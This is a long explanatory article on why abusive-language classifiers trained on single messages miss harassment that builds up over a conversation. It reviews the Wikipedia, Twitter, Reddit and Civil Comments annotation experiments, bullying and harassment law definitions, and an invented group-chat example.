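# Context-aware detection of abusive language: why datasets of single messages miss harassment that builds up over a conversation

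## What a message-level dataset is, and what harassment is

Abusive language detection is a branch of natural language processing that tries to identify insults, threats, hate speech and harassment in online text automatically. Platforms use this software to delete posts, hide them or queue them for a human moderator. Most of it learns from examples. People called annotators read thousands of posts and mark the abusive ones, and a program called a classifier adjusts its internal numbers to match their marks as often as possible. The classifier therefore learns to reproduce the annotators' judgments, including their failure to recognize some kinds of abuse.

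A message-level dataset is a collection of single posts, each labelled abusive or not without the exchange around it. That conversation is usually the largest omission. Cheng, Silva and colleagues observed in *Session-Based Cyberbullying Detection* (2021) that most computational work on cyberbullying had focused on individual posts or users, with little attention to how bullying unfolds between people. Context-aware detection is an attempt to restore some of the missing context by giving annotators, classifiers or both the earlier posts and some information about who is talking to whom.

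### How researchers make a message-level dataset

The Wikipedia comment dataset is a good example because its creators described each step of building it. Every Wikipedia article and user page has a talk page where editors discuss it. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, extracted 63 million talk-page comments from 2004 to 2015. They used the full edit history because a snapshot of the current pages would miss personal attacks, which editors often delete quickly.

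They then took a random sample of 37,611 comments to label, but fewer than one in a hundred were attacks, which gives a classifier little to learn from. So they added 78,126 comments by users whom administrators had blocked for personal attacks, taking five comments from around the time of each block. Attacks made up 16.9% of this second sample and 11.7% of the two samples combined.

Crowd-workers read the plain text of each comment and judged whether it contained a personal attack or harassment. They could mark the attack as targeting the recipient, targeting a third party, quoting someone else's attack, or being of another kind. The researchers had tried several wordings of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. At least ten people judged each comment, and the majority judgment determined its label. Agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's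 alpha of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

The last step was to train the classifiers. In 2016 these were simple models, logistic regression and small neural networks over short strings of words or characters, and are now long out of date. Their input matters more here. Wulczyn and colleagues deliberately used only the text of the comment and left out the author's past behaviour and the surrounding discussion. They had decent reasons, since anyone could test the model by typing in a sentence, and it could run on sites other than Wikipedia. The model gave each comment a score between 0 and 1, and comments above a chosen threshold counted as attacks. By their measures, the scores were as good as the pooled judgement of three crowd-workers.

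When seven of ten people call a comment an attack, the comment can be labeled "attack" or 0.7 in the training data. Classifiers trained on the fractional labels did better, even at predicting the majority's verdict. Wulczyn and colleagues had tried these labels because people may judge the same comment differently, so there is arguably no single true label. Some of the disagreement may also come from annotators imagining different situations behind the same words, though we cannot tell how much from the data.

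A companion set of labels covers toxicity, a broader notion than personal attack. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) defined a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make you leave ...". Several of them worked at Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API, a service that scores comments for toxicity. Although the definition refers to a discussion, each label applies to a single comment. Dixon and colleagues also found that early models gave high toxicity scores to the sentence "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but only 0.5% of comments overall, so the models associated it with toxicity. Adding harmless sentences containing such words to the training data reduced the bias without reducing accuracy, but the labels still applied to single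 comments.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

Studies of these systems commonly use four measures. Precision is the share of flagged items that are abusive. Recall is the share of abusive items that the system flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is low if either is low. The base rate is the share of all items in the dataset or on the platform that are abusive.

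Wulczyn and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.425 for the Wikipedia classifier, at which precision, recall and F1 were all 0.63. The classifier wrongly flagged 0.34% of harmless comments. In 100,000 comments with the random sample's base rate of 0.9%, there would be 900 attacks, of which the classifier would catch 567. It would also flag about 337 of the 99,100 harmless comments, so more than a third of its flags would be wrong.

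If the error rates stayed fixed, precision would rise to about 97% at a base rate of 16.9%, the rate among blocked users, and fall to about 16% at one attack in a thousand. The real precision for blocked users would probably be lower, because people in the middle of a quarrel write more borderline comments. Precision measured on a dataset rich in abuse is thus a poor guide to precision on a platform where abuse is rare. Cheng and colleagues raised the same problem for cyberbullying, where researchers favour material with a high share of negative content to get enough positive examples, and the classifier is then used on a very different mixture.

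### Harassment in bullying research, in law and in psychology

This matters mainly because the fields that have studied harassment longest mostly don't define it as a property of single messages.

Systematic research on bullying began in Scandinavian schools in the 1970s, and the standard definition comes from the psychologist Dan Olweus. In *A Profile of Bullying at School* (2003), Olweus described the victim as a student "exposed, repeatedly and over time, to negative actions" by one or more others. Under this definition, the actions must be intentional and repeated, and a power imbalance must make it hard for the target to defend themselves. Negative actions include blows, insults, mean faces, rumours and shutting someone out of a group. In *School bullying* (2013), Olweus insisted that researchers keep bullying apart from aggression in general.

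The corresponding distinction online is between cyberaggression, which is any deliberate use of digital media to harm someone, and cyberbullying, which adds repetition and a power imbalance. A single post can at most hint at intent. It can show repetition only by referring to earlier events, and it rarely shows who has more power. A "cyberbullying" dataset made up of single hurtful posts is therefore a dataset of cyberaggression.

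The three criteria are disputed. *Prevalence Rates of Bullying* (2024) describes newer definitions that replace intent with unwanted behaviour that may cause harm, or that refer to goal-directed behaviour such as seeking popularity. Young people seem to give more weight to harm than researchers do, and according to *Causes of bullying among young people and protective mechanisms and preventative factors* (2025), they may call a single incident bullying if it is hurtful enough. A working group convened by UNESCO and the World Anti-Bullying Forum agreed on a compromise, which the UNESCO Chair on Bullying and Cyberbullying published as *School Bullying, An Inclusive Definition* (2024). Under this definition, bullying is "often repeated", but the perpetrator need not mean harm, and a single online post can count if others are highly likely to share it.

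That last clause is the best argument in this literature for message-level labels, but it supports them only partly. Whether others will share a post depends on the audience and the target's standing in it, and both are hard to judge from the post's wording. The working group also defined power imbalance in more social terms than Olweus had, tying it to the norms of the school and of society.

In England and Wales, the *Protection from Harassment Act 1997* requires a course of conduct, which under section 7 means conduct on at least two occasions when it is directed at one person. Conduct includes speech, and harassing someone includes alarming them or causing them distress. The section does not require the words on either occasion to be offensive in themselves. Under section 1, a sender ought to know that conduct is harassment if a reasonable person "in possession of the same information"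 would think it was, but a crowd-worker reading one comment has almost none of that information.

US federal stalking law has a similar core but a higher threshold. Section 2261A of *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* covers anyone who, intending to kill, injure, harass or intimidate, uses electronic communication for a course of conduct that puts the target in reasonable fear of death or serious injury, or that causes or could be expected to cause substantial emotional distress. *18 U.S.C. § 2266* (2017) defines the course of conduct as a pattern of "2 or more acts, evidencing a continuity of purpose". Continuity of purpose is a relation between acts, so labelling each act separately cannot record it, however careful the labelling is.

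Statutes set out when a court may punish someone, and a platform may reasonably act much earlier. But toxicity scores for single messages can differ from the legal test in either direction. A single vile message from a stranger gets a high score, but it is not a course of conduct towards the recipient. Twenty polite messages from a former partner who has been told to stop may well be one, though each would score close to zero.

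Psychologists studying children drew a related distinction between direct and indirect aggression. Indirect aggression is harm done without open attack, for example by exclusion, rumour, insinuation or manipulation. In *Is Indirect Aggression Typical of Females?*, Lagerspetz, Björkqvist and Peltonen (1988) studied 167 Finnish pupils aged 11 and 12, using interviews and the pupils' ratings of themselves and their classmates. Girls used indirect aggression more often than boys, who more often attacked openly. A follow-up by Björkqvist, Lagerspetz and Kaukiainen (1992) compared several age groups and concluded that the distinction between direct and indirect strategies described the children's behaviour better than the older one between physical and verbal strategies. In the 1990s, Nicki Crick and Jennifer Grotpeter studied much the same behaviour under the name relational aggression, emphasising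 damage to friendships and social standing.

Lundh, Daukantaité and Wångby-Lundh (2014), in *Direct and indirect aggression and victimization in adolescents*, cite a large meta-analysis that found only a trivial difference between girls' and boys' use of indirect aggression, though they treat boys' greater use of direct aggression as established. The distinction between direct and indirect aggression has more support. In the statistical studies they review, physical violence and overt verbal attacks form one group, and manipulating relationships or damaging someone's position forms the other. The two correlate strongly, so they often come from the same people. Insults are therefore grouped with punches rather than with rumours. Toxicity labels emphasise rudeness and disrespect, so they mainly capture the verbal half of direct aggression.

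Indirect aggression is also hard to detect because people use indirect means to hide that they intend harm. Björkqvist therefore doubted that they would report their own indirect aggression honestly. An annotator who sees only one message is even less likely to recognize it, because a message that its author can plausibly deny will look innocent to a stranger. Indirect aggression still appears to cause real harm. Lundh and colleagues surveyed 893 Swedish pupils twice, a year apart, and found that indirect victimization predicted later emotional and conduct problems, which in turn predicted more victimization. These findings are correlations based on self-reports, so they do not establish what causes what.

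### Two separate claims about context

A message-level dataset treats a label as a function of the message's text alone. The definitions above suggest that the label also depends on the history of the conversation and the relationship between the people in it.

The first claim is that context can change what a single message means. "See you after school" is an arrangement between friends, but a threat from someone who promised a beating that morning. A classifier of the form f(message) must give both the same label because the text is the same. If it is well trained, its score is an average over all the situations in which people write those words. If one use in two hundred is a threat, the ideal score is 0.005. Better training brings the score closer to 0.005, which doesn't help the person receiving the threat.

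Judging each message alone can also mistake the victim for the bully, because the victim's reply may look like the worst message in the exchange. Yi and Zubiaga (2022) point out in *Session-based Cyberbullying Detection in Social Media* that both may use offensive words, the victim in self-defence.

The Wikipedia data contain some evidence that a conversation's history is informative. Wulczyn and colleagues ran their classifier on talk-page comments from 2015 and found that 15.6% of comments next to an attack were also attacks, compared with 0.7% of those next to a harmless comment. A classifier could use this clustering to improve its predictions, but the figures don't show that reading the neighbouring comments would change anyone's judgement of a given comment, as the first claim requires.

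The second claim is that a series of messages can be harmful even if no single message in it is. The function f can't represent this, because the label belongs to the whole series, F(message 1, message 2, ..., message n, relationship), and even a fully informed reader might not attach it to any single message. The legal idea of a course of conduct supports this second claim.

The two claims call for different remedies. If only the first is true, researchers can keep one label per message and show annotators the preceding conversation. If the second is true, they have to label a larger unit, such as a session (an initial post or chat opening and all the messages that follow it). The claims also have to be tested separately. If annotators in an experiment rarely change their verdict on a comment after reading the previous one, that is evidence against the first claim, at least for that kind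 of comment, but it has no bearing on the second.

### Eight messages to one pupil

An invented example illustrates the second claim. Thirteen-year-old Maya has just joined her class's group chat. A message-level classifier scores each message and flags any that score above 0.5. Over one week, four classmates send her eight messages.

On Monday Maya reads "oh, you're in this chat too" (score 0.04) and "we've got enough people for Friday, sorry" (0.03). On Tuesday somebody writes "nice jumper" (0.02). On Wednesday she gets "same jumper! day three, we're counting" (0.07) and "did your mum pick it" (0.10). On Thursday she asks them to leave her alone, and they answer "nobody's doing anything, relax" (0.08) and "don't cry again" (0.28). On Saturday she gets a photograph of the party with the words "shame you were busy" (0.05).

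By Olweus's criteria this is bullying, or very close to it, because the hostility recurs, it is four people against one, and part of it is exclusion. The classifier flags none of the messages. Each score is defensible, since most people who write "nice jumper" mean it as a compliment.

An obvious fix is to combine the scores of individual messages. For comparison, two friends might swear at each other during a football match in eight messages that score 0.40 each, and a group might exchange forty messages about homework that score 0.02 each.

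| Way of combining scores | Eight messages to Maya | Eight messages between friends | Forty messages about homework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Sum | 0.67 | 3.20 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

Taking the highest score misses Maya's week because even its rudest message is mild. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would flag the week, but it would also flag the friends and many other people. Adding up the scores accounts for accumulation, but any cut-off low enough to flag Maya's total of 0.67 also flags the friends, whose total is 3.20, and the homework group, which only talks a lot. Averaging removes the effect of length but still gives the friends a score five times as high as Maya's.

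A cleverer formula will not help, because every message between the friends scores higher than every message sent to Maya. Any rule under which a higher score never makes a flag less likely must therefore flag the friends whenever it flags Maya's classmates. Reducing each message to a number discards the information that distinguishes the two chats. Several people send messages to Maya, keep returning to the same jumper and the same party, and continue after she has asked them to stop. The two friends insult each other, and neither minds.

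A classifier that read a whole week of messages at once would at least have the relevant text. But a message-level dataset contains only separate messages, so it can't be used to train such a classifier or, perhaps more seriously, to test whether it works.

### Conversational, relational and community context

"Context" in this literature refers to several kinds of information, and a dataset may record one kind and lack the others. Conversational context is the earlier posts in the same exchange. In the invented case, it includes Maya's request to be left alone, which makes "relax" a refusal of that request rather than reassurance.

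Relational context is the relationship between sender and target. Its visible signs, called relational cues, include friendship, rank, past contact and the number of people on each side. Relational context also includes power imbalance, which may not be visible in a transcript. Yi and Zubiaga give the examples of a user who has more technical skill than the target and a popular user who abuses less popular ones.

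Community context is the set of norms in the place where the exchange happens. Swearing that goes unnoticed in a gaming chat may be a serious breach on a support forum. Wulczyn and colleagues acknowledged a version of this problem in their data. They knew little about the 4,053 crowd-workers who labelled it, and those workers' idea of a personal attack might differ from that of Wikipedia's editors.

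Earlier posts are easier to collect than information about relationships. They are often in the same public record as the post in question, and on Wikipedia the full history was available from the start. To study relationships, a researcher needs profiles, contact lists or years of past messages. Cheng and colleagues note that users may not want to share these and that platforms have restricted access to them. A teenager may also object to a parent seeing what a detection tool has read.

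## Wikipedia comments and tweets judged with and without the conversation

The simplest way to test whether context changes the meaning of single messages is to have people label the same messages with and without the conversation and count the labels that change. In the two best-known experiments of this kind, context made Wikipedia comments look more toxic but made tweets look less abusive. *Graphically Speaking* (2025) still presents these as contrasting findings, but differences in how many abusive-looking messages each sample contained to begin with explain much of the contrast.

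### Two groups read 250 Wikipedia comments

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) reported in *Toxicity Detection* that nobody had yet published even basic statistics on how often context matters. They took 250 random replies from Wikipedia talk pages, each between 10 and 400 characters long. One group of crowd-workers saw each comment on its own, while another group, with no workers in common, also saw the discussion title and the parent post (the post being replied to). Three workers from each group judged each comment using the definition of toxicity from Jigsaw's earlier work, and the researchers rounded the average judgment to a yes or a no.

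Workers tended to ignore the context completely in trials that showed more of the thread. To get them to read it, the researchers showed only one earlier comment and asked whether it was less toxic than the comment being judged, more toxic or equally toxic.

| | Toxic with context | Not toxic with context |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic alone | 7 | 4 |
| Not toxic alone | 9 | 230 |

Annotators who didn't see the context labelled 11 comments toxic, and those who did labelled 16. Thirteen comments (5.2%) were context-sensitive, meaning their label changed when annotators saw the conversation. One of the comments that looked toxic only in isolation contained the words "Burn a gay?". The parent comment was about a flame on top of a gay pride emblem, and the writer of the reply was asking how people might interpret the picture.

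The change in 5.2% of labels understates the effect of context on toxic comments, because almost all the comments were harmless either way. A classifier that reproduced the context-free labels perfectly would agree with the in-context labels on 237 of the 250 comments, an accuracy of 94.8%. Yet it would find only 7 of the 16 comments that were toxic in context, a recall of 44%, and 4 of its 11 flags would be wrong. Its accuracy would be only 1.2 percentage points higher than the 93.6% achieved by a program that never flagged anything.

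These results rest on very few comments, and the 95% confidence interval around 5.2% runs from roughly 3% to 9%. More seriously, the researchers never had two groups judge the same comments under the same conditions, so we don't know how many labels would have changed just because the raters were different. With three raters per group, it could be a lot. Suppose 20 of the 250 comments would each seem toxic to three in ten readers, whether or not they saw the parent comment. A panel of three would label such a comment toxic 22% of the time, and two panels would disagree about it 34% of the time. About seven labels would then change even if context had no effect.

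The direction of the change is also uncertain in this small set. Pavlopoulos and colleagues report that the rise from 11 to 16 was statistically significant. But if each of the 13 changes had been equally likely to go either way, there would have been about a 13% chance of nine or more going up.

Their larger dataset is better evidence that context increases the number of comments judged toxic. Workers labelled 10,000 random comments without context and a different 10,000 with the parent comment and discussion title. They judged 59 comments toxic in the first set (0.6%) and 151 in the second (1.5%), a difference far too large to be due to chance. Because no comment appeared in both sets, we can't count how many judgments context changed. But if the two sets were alike, workers would have judged at least 92 of the 151 toxic comments (61%) harmless without context.

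Another possible explanation is that the workers who saw the parent looked harder for toxicity because only they had to answer an extra question about how toxic the parent was.

### Classifiers that could read the parent comment

Pavlopoulos and colleagues then used the larger dataset to test whether context helps classifiers. Some of their models took only the comment as input. Others also took the parent comment, either through a second network or joined to the comment with a marker between them. The strongest models they trained were versions of BERT, a Google language model that researchers adapt to a task with further training.

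The researchers tested every model against in-context labels and measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would score 50%. BERT scored between 73.5% and 75.9% when given only the comment, and between 73.3% and 74.6% when also given the parent. Perspective, which the researchers could not retrain, rose from 79.3% to 81.9% when they joined the parent's text to the comment. A version of BERT trained on 100,000 news comments rose from 78.1% to 81.7%. Neither gain was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that they had no evidence that context improves classifiers.

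Pavlopoulos and colleagues suggest that context-sensitive comments were too rare to affect the scores. This doesn't fit AUC very well, though it would be a good explanation if they had measured accuracy. AUC depends on how a model ranks the toxic comments, and context-sensitive comments are not rare among those, making up 9 of the 16 in the small dataset.

A shortage of examples seems more likely to be the main problem. Each model trained on in-context labels had 6,000 training comments, of which about 90 were toxic, and each test set contained about 30 toxic comments. The standard errors were as high as 3.9 points. An experiment this small could easily miss a useful improvement, so it is fair to say that it found no evidence that context helps, but not that context doesn't help. The models are also now outdated, and Yue and Vance (2026) note in *"You" Is Not Toxic* that Perspective will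 end service at the end of 2026.

### The same pool of workers labelled 8,018 tweets twice

The Twitter experiment was larger and in some ways better designed. Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, started from a public dataset of about 100,000 tweets that other researchers had labelled one at a time. In August and September 2019, Menini and colleagues asked Twitter for the threads around these tweets. About half the tweets were still available, and 8,018 of those had at least one earlier tweet in the thread.

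Crowd-workers first labelled the 8,018 tweets with the earlier tweets in view. About three months later, the researchers had workers from the same pool label the tweets without the earlier ones, under the same guidelines. Using the same pool makes it much less likely that differences between the workers, rather than the missing context, changed the labels. However, there were only three judgments per tweet, and the researchers did not repeat either condition.

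The workers labeled 1,472 tweets (18%) abusive when they read them alone and 800 (10%) when they read them in context. In one example, a user jokes about ringing up people who haven't answered an email and swearing at them. A second user plays along by replying "I'm fucking hanging up now". Without the first tweet, the reply looks like real aggression.

Swearing explains a good part of the difference. Menini and colleagues checked each tweet against a list of profanities and computed the phi coefficient, which measures how closely two yes-or-no properties go together, with 0 for no association and 1 for a perfect one. The coefficient between profanity and the abusive label was 0.77 for tweets read alone and 0.39 for tweets read in context. Readers who saw only the tweet mostly treated swearing as abuse, but the thread sometimes also supplied relational context by showing that the two people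 were friends.

Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021), in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, re-examined the 1,070 tweets whose labels changed when annotators saw the conversation. In 81% of them, the label went from abusive to not abusive. Together with Menini's totals, this implies that 601 tweets were labelled abusive both with and without context, 871 only when read alone and 199 only in context.

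A program that reproduced the context-free labels perfectly would therefore make mostly false alarms on Twitter, whereas on Wikipedia it would miss more than half of the toxic comments. It would find 601 of the 800 tweets that were abusive in context, a recall of 75%, but 871 of its 1,472 flags would be wrong, for a precision of 41%. Its accuracy on the tweets would be 86.7%, lower than the 90.0% for a program that never flagged anything.

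Some of the changed labels are noise. One of the three researchers read all 1,070 tweets with changed labels and judged that context had been necessary in 55% of cases. In 31%, the workers had made a mistake in one of the two rounds, and in the remaining 14%, the tweet was unclear with or without context. By this estimate, context changed the label of about 590 tweets, or 7% of the sample. This is only one person's judgment, but there is no better estimate of the noise in either experiment.

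Menini and colleagues also observed that workers found less abuse as the context got longer. Anuchitanukul and colleagues repeat this as a finding about context, but the label counts suggest a different interpretation.

| Earlier tweets in the thread | Tweets | Abusive alone | Abusive in context | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,493 | 20.0% | 11.6% | 8.4 |
| 2 to 5 | 3,355 | 18.1% | 9.7% | 8.5 |
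| 6 or more | 1,170 | 14.1% | 6.2% | 7.9 |

Workers who read the tweets alone couldn't have known how long each thread was, yet they labeled tweets from long threads abusive less often. Seeing the context lowered the share labeled abusive by about eight points at every length. That removed 42% of the abusive labels in the shortest threads and 56% in the longest, so a longer context may have had some effect of its own. But most of the difference between 11.6% and 6.2% was already present when workers read the tweets alone. A likely reason is that people who keep talking for seven tweets or more tend to be on good terms.

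### What BERT's lower score on tweets means

Menini and colleagues trained BERT and two weaker kinds of classifier on both sets of labels. They report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for abusive and harmless tweets. BERT scored 0.893 with context-free labels and only the tweet as input. With in-context labels and earlier tweets added to the input, it scored 0.756 to 0.766, depending on how many earlier tweets it received. Almost all of the drop was on abusive tweets, where F1 fell from 0.83 to about 0.56. The other classifiers' scores fell too.

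The in-context set has fewer abusive tweets to learn from, but this does not explain the drop. When the researchers cut both sets to 800 abusive and 6,456 harmless tweets, BERT scored 0.903 without context and between 0.766 and 0.783 with it.

This experiment gave the model more input and also changed the labels it had to predict, so it can't show that context confuses classifiers. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) nevertheless cites it as a demonstration that naively adding large amounts of context "can do more harm than good". Menini and colleagues did not train a model on the in-context labels without giving it the context, and isolating the effect of the input would require comparing that model's score with 0.76.

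The drop does show that the in-context labels are harder to predict. This is unsurprising given the phi coefficients, since a list of swear words predicts the context-free labels much better than the in-context ones. Menini and colleagues draw roughly the same conclusion, and add that the high scores in standard abuse detection may be overly optimistic.

One hint about the missing comparison comes from the in-context condition, where BERT did about equally well with one, two, three or all of the earlier tweets.

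The other hint is that the imaginary classifier, which copies the context-free labels perfectly, would have a macro F1 of about 0.73 against the in-context labels, slightly below BERT's. So BERT learned something that the context-free labels don't contain. It may have learned this from the earlier tweets, or it may have learned from the in-context labels that swearing is often harmless, which it could have done without using any context. Later classifiers have done better with earlier posts as input, and Anuchitanukul and colleagues reported gains in 2021 from models that represent the structure of the conversation.

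### Why context raised toxicity on Wikipedia and lowered abuse on Twitter

Menini and colleagues noted that their result was the opposite of the Wikipedia one, and pointed to the different platform, the smaller amount of context on Wikipedia and the size of the 250-comment sample. The makeup of the samples probably matters more. A message can lose an abusive label only if it had one when read alone, and the share of such messages was more than four times as large in the Twitter sample as in the Wikipedia sample.

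| | Wikipedia, small dataset | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive or toxic alone | 11 of 250 (4.4%) | 1,472 of 8,018 (18.4%) |
| Share of these that lost the label in context | 36% | 59% |
| Share of the other messages that gained the label in context | 3.8% | 3.0% |

On both platforms, between 3% and 4% of the messages that looked harmless alone were judged abusive in context. If the Twitter sample had followed Wikipedia's rates, 535 tweets would have lost the abusive label and 246 would have gained it, so the abusive share would still have fallen, from 18.4% to 14.8%. If the 250 Wikipedia comments had followed Twitter's rates, the number of toxic comments would have risen from 11 to about 12.

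So the same effect of context on individual messages can raise the total number judged abusive in one sample and lower it in another. With Wikipedia's rates, the total rises if fewer than about 9% of messages look abusive alone, and with Twitter's rates, if fewer than about 5% do. In the larger Wikipedia dataset, only 0.6% of comments were judged toxic alone, so context could remove very few toxic labels. The Wikipedia rates are based on 13 changed labels and could be far off, but the argument holds if they are roughly right.

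It is therefore more useful to ask how often context reveals abuse in messages that looked harmless, and how often it clears messages that looked abusive, than to ask whether context raises or lowers perceived abuse without giving a base rate. Missing abuse and wrongly flagging harmless messages are separate errors with different consequences, and both experiments found many of each.

Abusive-looking tweets also lost their label more often than abusive-looking Wikipedia comments did (59% against 36%), which composition doesn't explain. With only 11 such comments on the Wikipedia side, this gap could be chance. If the gap is real, missing tweets are a plausible explanation. Menini and colleagues could retrieve only 38% of the tweets that the original dataset had marked as abusive or hateful, compared with 55% of the rest. Some users had deleted their tweets, and Twitter had suspended some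 accounts. The abusive-looking tweets that survived until 2019 were presumably milder and included a larger share of jokes between friends. Missing tweets also leave gaps in the threads, so a worker may have seen a reply without the insult that provoked it. Pavlopoulos and colleagues drew their comments from a corpus of Wikipedia's complete conversational history, where missing messages are less of a problem.

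The platforms also differ in how people talk. On talk pages, editors often deal with strangers, and hostility can take the form of sarcasm that readers understand only if they see the comment above it. Pavlopoulos and colleagues give the example of "Great argument!" as a reply to someone who has just called another person stupid. On Twitter, friends swear at each other in public. These differences are plausible, but neither experiment tested them.

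The amount of context is a weaker explanation. Wikipedia workers saw one earlier comment, while Twitter workers saw all the context the researchers could retrieve. Yet the share of tweets judged abusive fell by 8.4 points even in threads with only one earlier tweet.

### Annotators' gender, politics and age

Both experiments treated crowd-workers as interchangeable. In *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations*, Madhyastha, Founta and Specia (2023) tested whether the effect of context depends on who is reading. They took 1,500 Reddit comments that moderators had removed and randomly split them into three batches of 500. They used one batch to compare women with men, another to compare left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning people, and the third to compare people under and over 30. In each group, three people judged each comment alone, and three others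 judged it with context.

Context here meant the title and image of the Reddit post, because all the comments replied directly to the post. The experiment is therefore more about a conversation's topic than its history.

| Annotators | Toxic, comment alone | Toxic, with title and image |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 50.6% | 55.7% |
| Men | 47.4% | 51.4% |
| Left-leaning | 27.4% | 34.8% |
| Centrist | 23.4% | 31.0% |
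| Right-leaning | 10.2% | 4.8% |
| Under 30 | 22.2% | 31.0% |
| 30 and over | 29.6% | 34.2% |

Six of the seven annotator groups found more toxicity with context, and the seventh, right-leaning annotators, found less. Across all individual judgments, the share marked toxic rose from 33.5% to 37.9% with context. Madhyastha and colleagues call the overall effect significant, but the p-value they print, which may be a misprint, is above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

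A bigger problem with this comparison is that annotators with context judged whether the whole sample was toxic, including the title and image. In 15.7% of the samples they called toxic, they marked only the title or image as the toxic part. Without these samples, the toxic share falls from 37.9% to about 32%, slightly below the share without context. The rise may therefore come entirely from unpleasant posts rather than from annotators judging the comments more harshly.

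The differences between political groups are more convincing. Left-leaning annotators called 27.4% of the comments toxic and right-leaning annotators 10.2% of the same comments, a larger gap than any that context produced. The political differences were statistically significant, while those between age groups were not. The fall among right-leaning annotators is harder to trust because it amounts to 27 comments and different people judged the two conditions. Since each person could label up to 50 comments, as few as 30 people may have produced each figure in the table.

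The table also indicates how noisy the judgments are. The batches were drawn at random from the same 1,500 comments, so they should have been about equally toxic. Yet without seeing any context, the men and women called about half of their batch toxic, while the two age groups called about a quarter of theirs toxic. Random sampling can't explain this difference, so it presumably comes from which people happened to do the work. If two sets of annotators can differ by 20 points under the same instructions, a difference of a few points between two other sets is weak evidence about the effect of context. The same caution applies to the Wikipedia experiment, where different people worked in the two conditions.

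Annotators agreed less when they saw the title and image. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement similar to Krippendorff's alpha, fell from 0.36 to 0.20 in the gender batch and from 0.22 to 0.10 in the age batch.

### Measuring and predicting context sensitivity

The Wikipedia experiment had only 250 comments labelled both with and without context, too few to train a model on the difference. Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) built a dataset of 10,000 posts for this purpose in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*. They drew the posts at random from Civil Comments, an archive of news-site comments already labelled for toxicity by people who saw each comment alone. Five new raters then judged each post after being shown the comment it replied to.

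Instead of forcing each post into a yes or a no, they compared the shares of raters who found it toxic:

δ(p) = s_oc(p) − s_ic(p)

Here s_oc(p) is the share of raters who called post p toxic out of context, and s_ic(p) is the share who called it toxic in context. A positive δ means that the post looked more toxic out of context. One commenter complained about people who had ruined their own country's environment and were now coming "here". Someone replied, "Do all Chinese look alike to you?" and accused the commenter of bigotry. Of the raters who saw only the reply, 70% called it toxic, but none of those who also saw the parent comment did, so δ is 0.70. By contrast, 36.6% of raters called "oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale" toxic when they saw it alone, and 80% did when they saw that it answered another taunt, so δ is about −0.43.

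Toxicity was the same with and without context (δ = 0) for 66.1% of the posts, fell in context for 24.3% and rose for 9.6%. 94.7% of the yes-or-no labels stayed the same, compared with 94.8% on Wikipedia. Xenos and colleagues describe the overall fall as consistent with the Wikipedia study, which four of them co-wrote, but that study found a rise.

Yue and Vance later reanalysed 9,903 of these posts, counting a post as toxic if at least half of its raters said so. The original raters judged 7.2% of the posts toxic, compared with 1.2% for raters who saw the parent post. This net fall of six points is larger than the 5.3% of labels that changed in the earlier paper, so the two papers must have used different cut-offs. At least five in six of the toxic labels disappeared, a much larger share than on Twitter. The in-context raters were a new panel, recruited for high accuracy from seven English-speaking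 countries, and they may have been less inclined to call posts toxic, with or without context. As on Wikipedia, the design can't separate the effect of the parent post from the effect of changing the panel.

δ is also a noisy measure for a single post. Xenos and colleagues give the number of original raters as ten per post, while Yue and Vance count only four for most comments in the archive. Even with ten raters alone and five in context, a post that one reader in five finds toxic under any conditions would have a δ that varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.22. Values of 0.2 or −0.2 will therefore be common in posts whose context makes no difference.

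With these caveats, the dataset supports a more specific claim about classifiers than the Wikipedia study could. Xenos and colleagues ran Perspective on the posts with and without the parent's text. The parent made no visible difference over the whole dataset, but it clearly reduced Perspective's error on posts with a δ of at least 0.2 in either direction. They infer that context helps on the posts where it matters, and that ordinary test sets contain too few of them for the benefit to show. This is probably right, but most posts in that subset were judged less toxic in context. Anything that lowered Perspective's scores would therefore have reduced the error there, including a harmless parent that merely diluted an offensive reply.

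They then tried to predict δ. Their best model, a version of BERT that read only the post and not its parent, was off by 9.2 percentage points on average, a modest improvement on the 11.6 points from always guessing the average δ. The model was better at ranking posts. It scored context-sensitive posts higher than other posts 80% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. Simply adding the parent's text did not help. People, too, can often tell that a post depends on context they haven't seen, as with a reply that consists of "NO!!"

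To test the model's usefulness, the researchers used it to pick the 250 posts most likely to be context-sensitive from about two million, and compared them with 250 random posts. New raters judged both sets with the parent in view. By the researchers' test, 99 of the chosen posts were context-sensitive (39.6%), compared with 43 of the random ones (17.2%). Reading the parent takes time and is often unnecessary, so a platform could use such a model to tell moderators when to do it. Researchers could use it to collect the posts that their datasets lack. Xenos and colleagues also retrained the model on additional posts it had labeled itself, which reduced its error somewhat further but helped little after four rounds.

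The 17.2% is not comparable with the 5.2% from Wikipedia, because its threshold for context sensitivity is much lower. A post counted as context-sensitive if δ was larger than the sum of the standard errors of its two shares. A post passes this test if two of ten raters call it toxic when they see it alone and none of five do so in context, because five identical answers have a standard error of zero. But this difference can arise by chance. If one reader in five finds the post toxic regardless of context, five readers will all call it harmless about a third of the time.

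The test also counts only positive values of δ, which mark posts that look worse without the conversation. A model that does well on it can therefore help prevent false alarms, but the "tattle tale" comment would count as a miss for anyone looking for abuse that only the conversation reveals.

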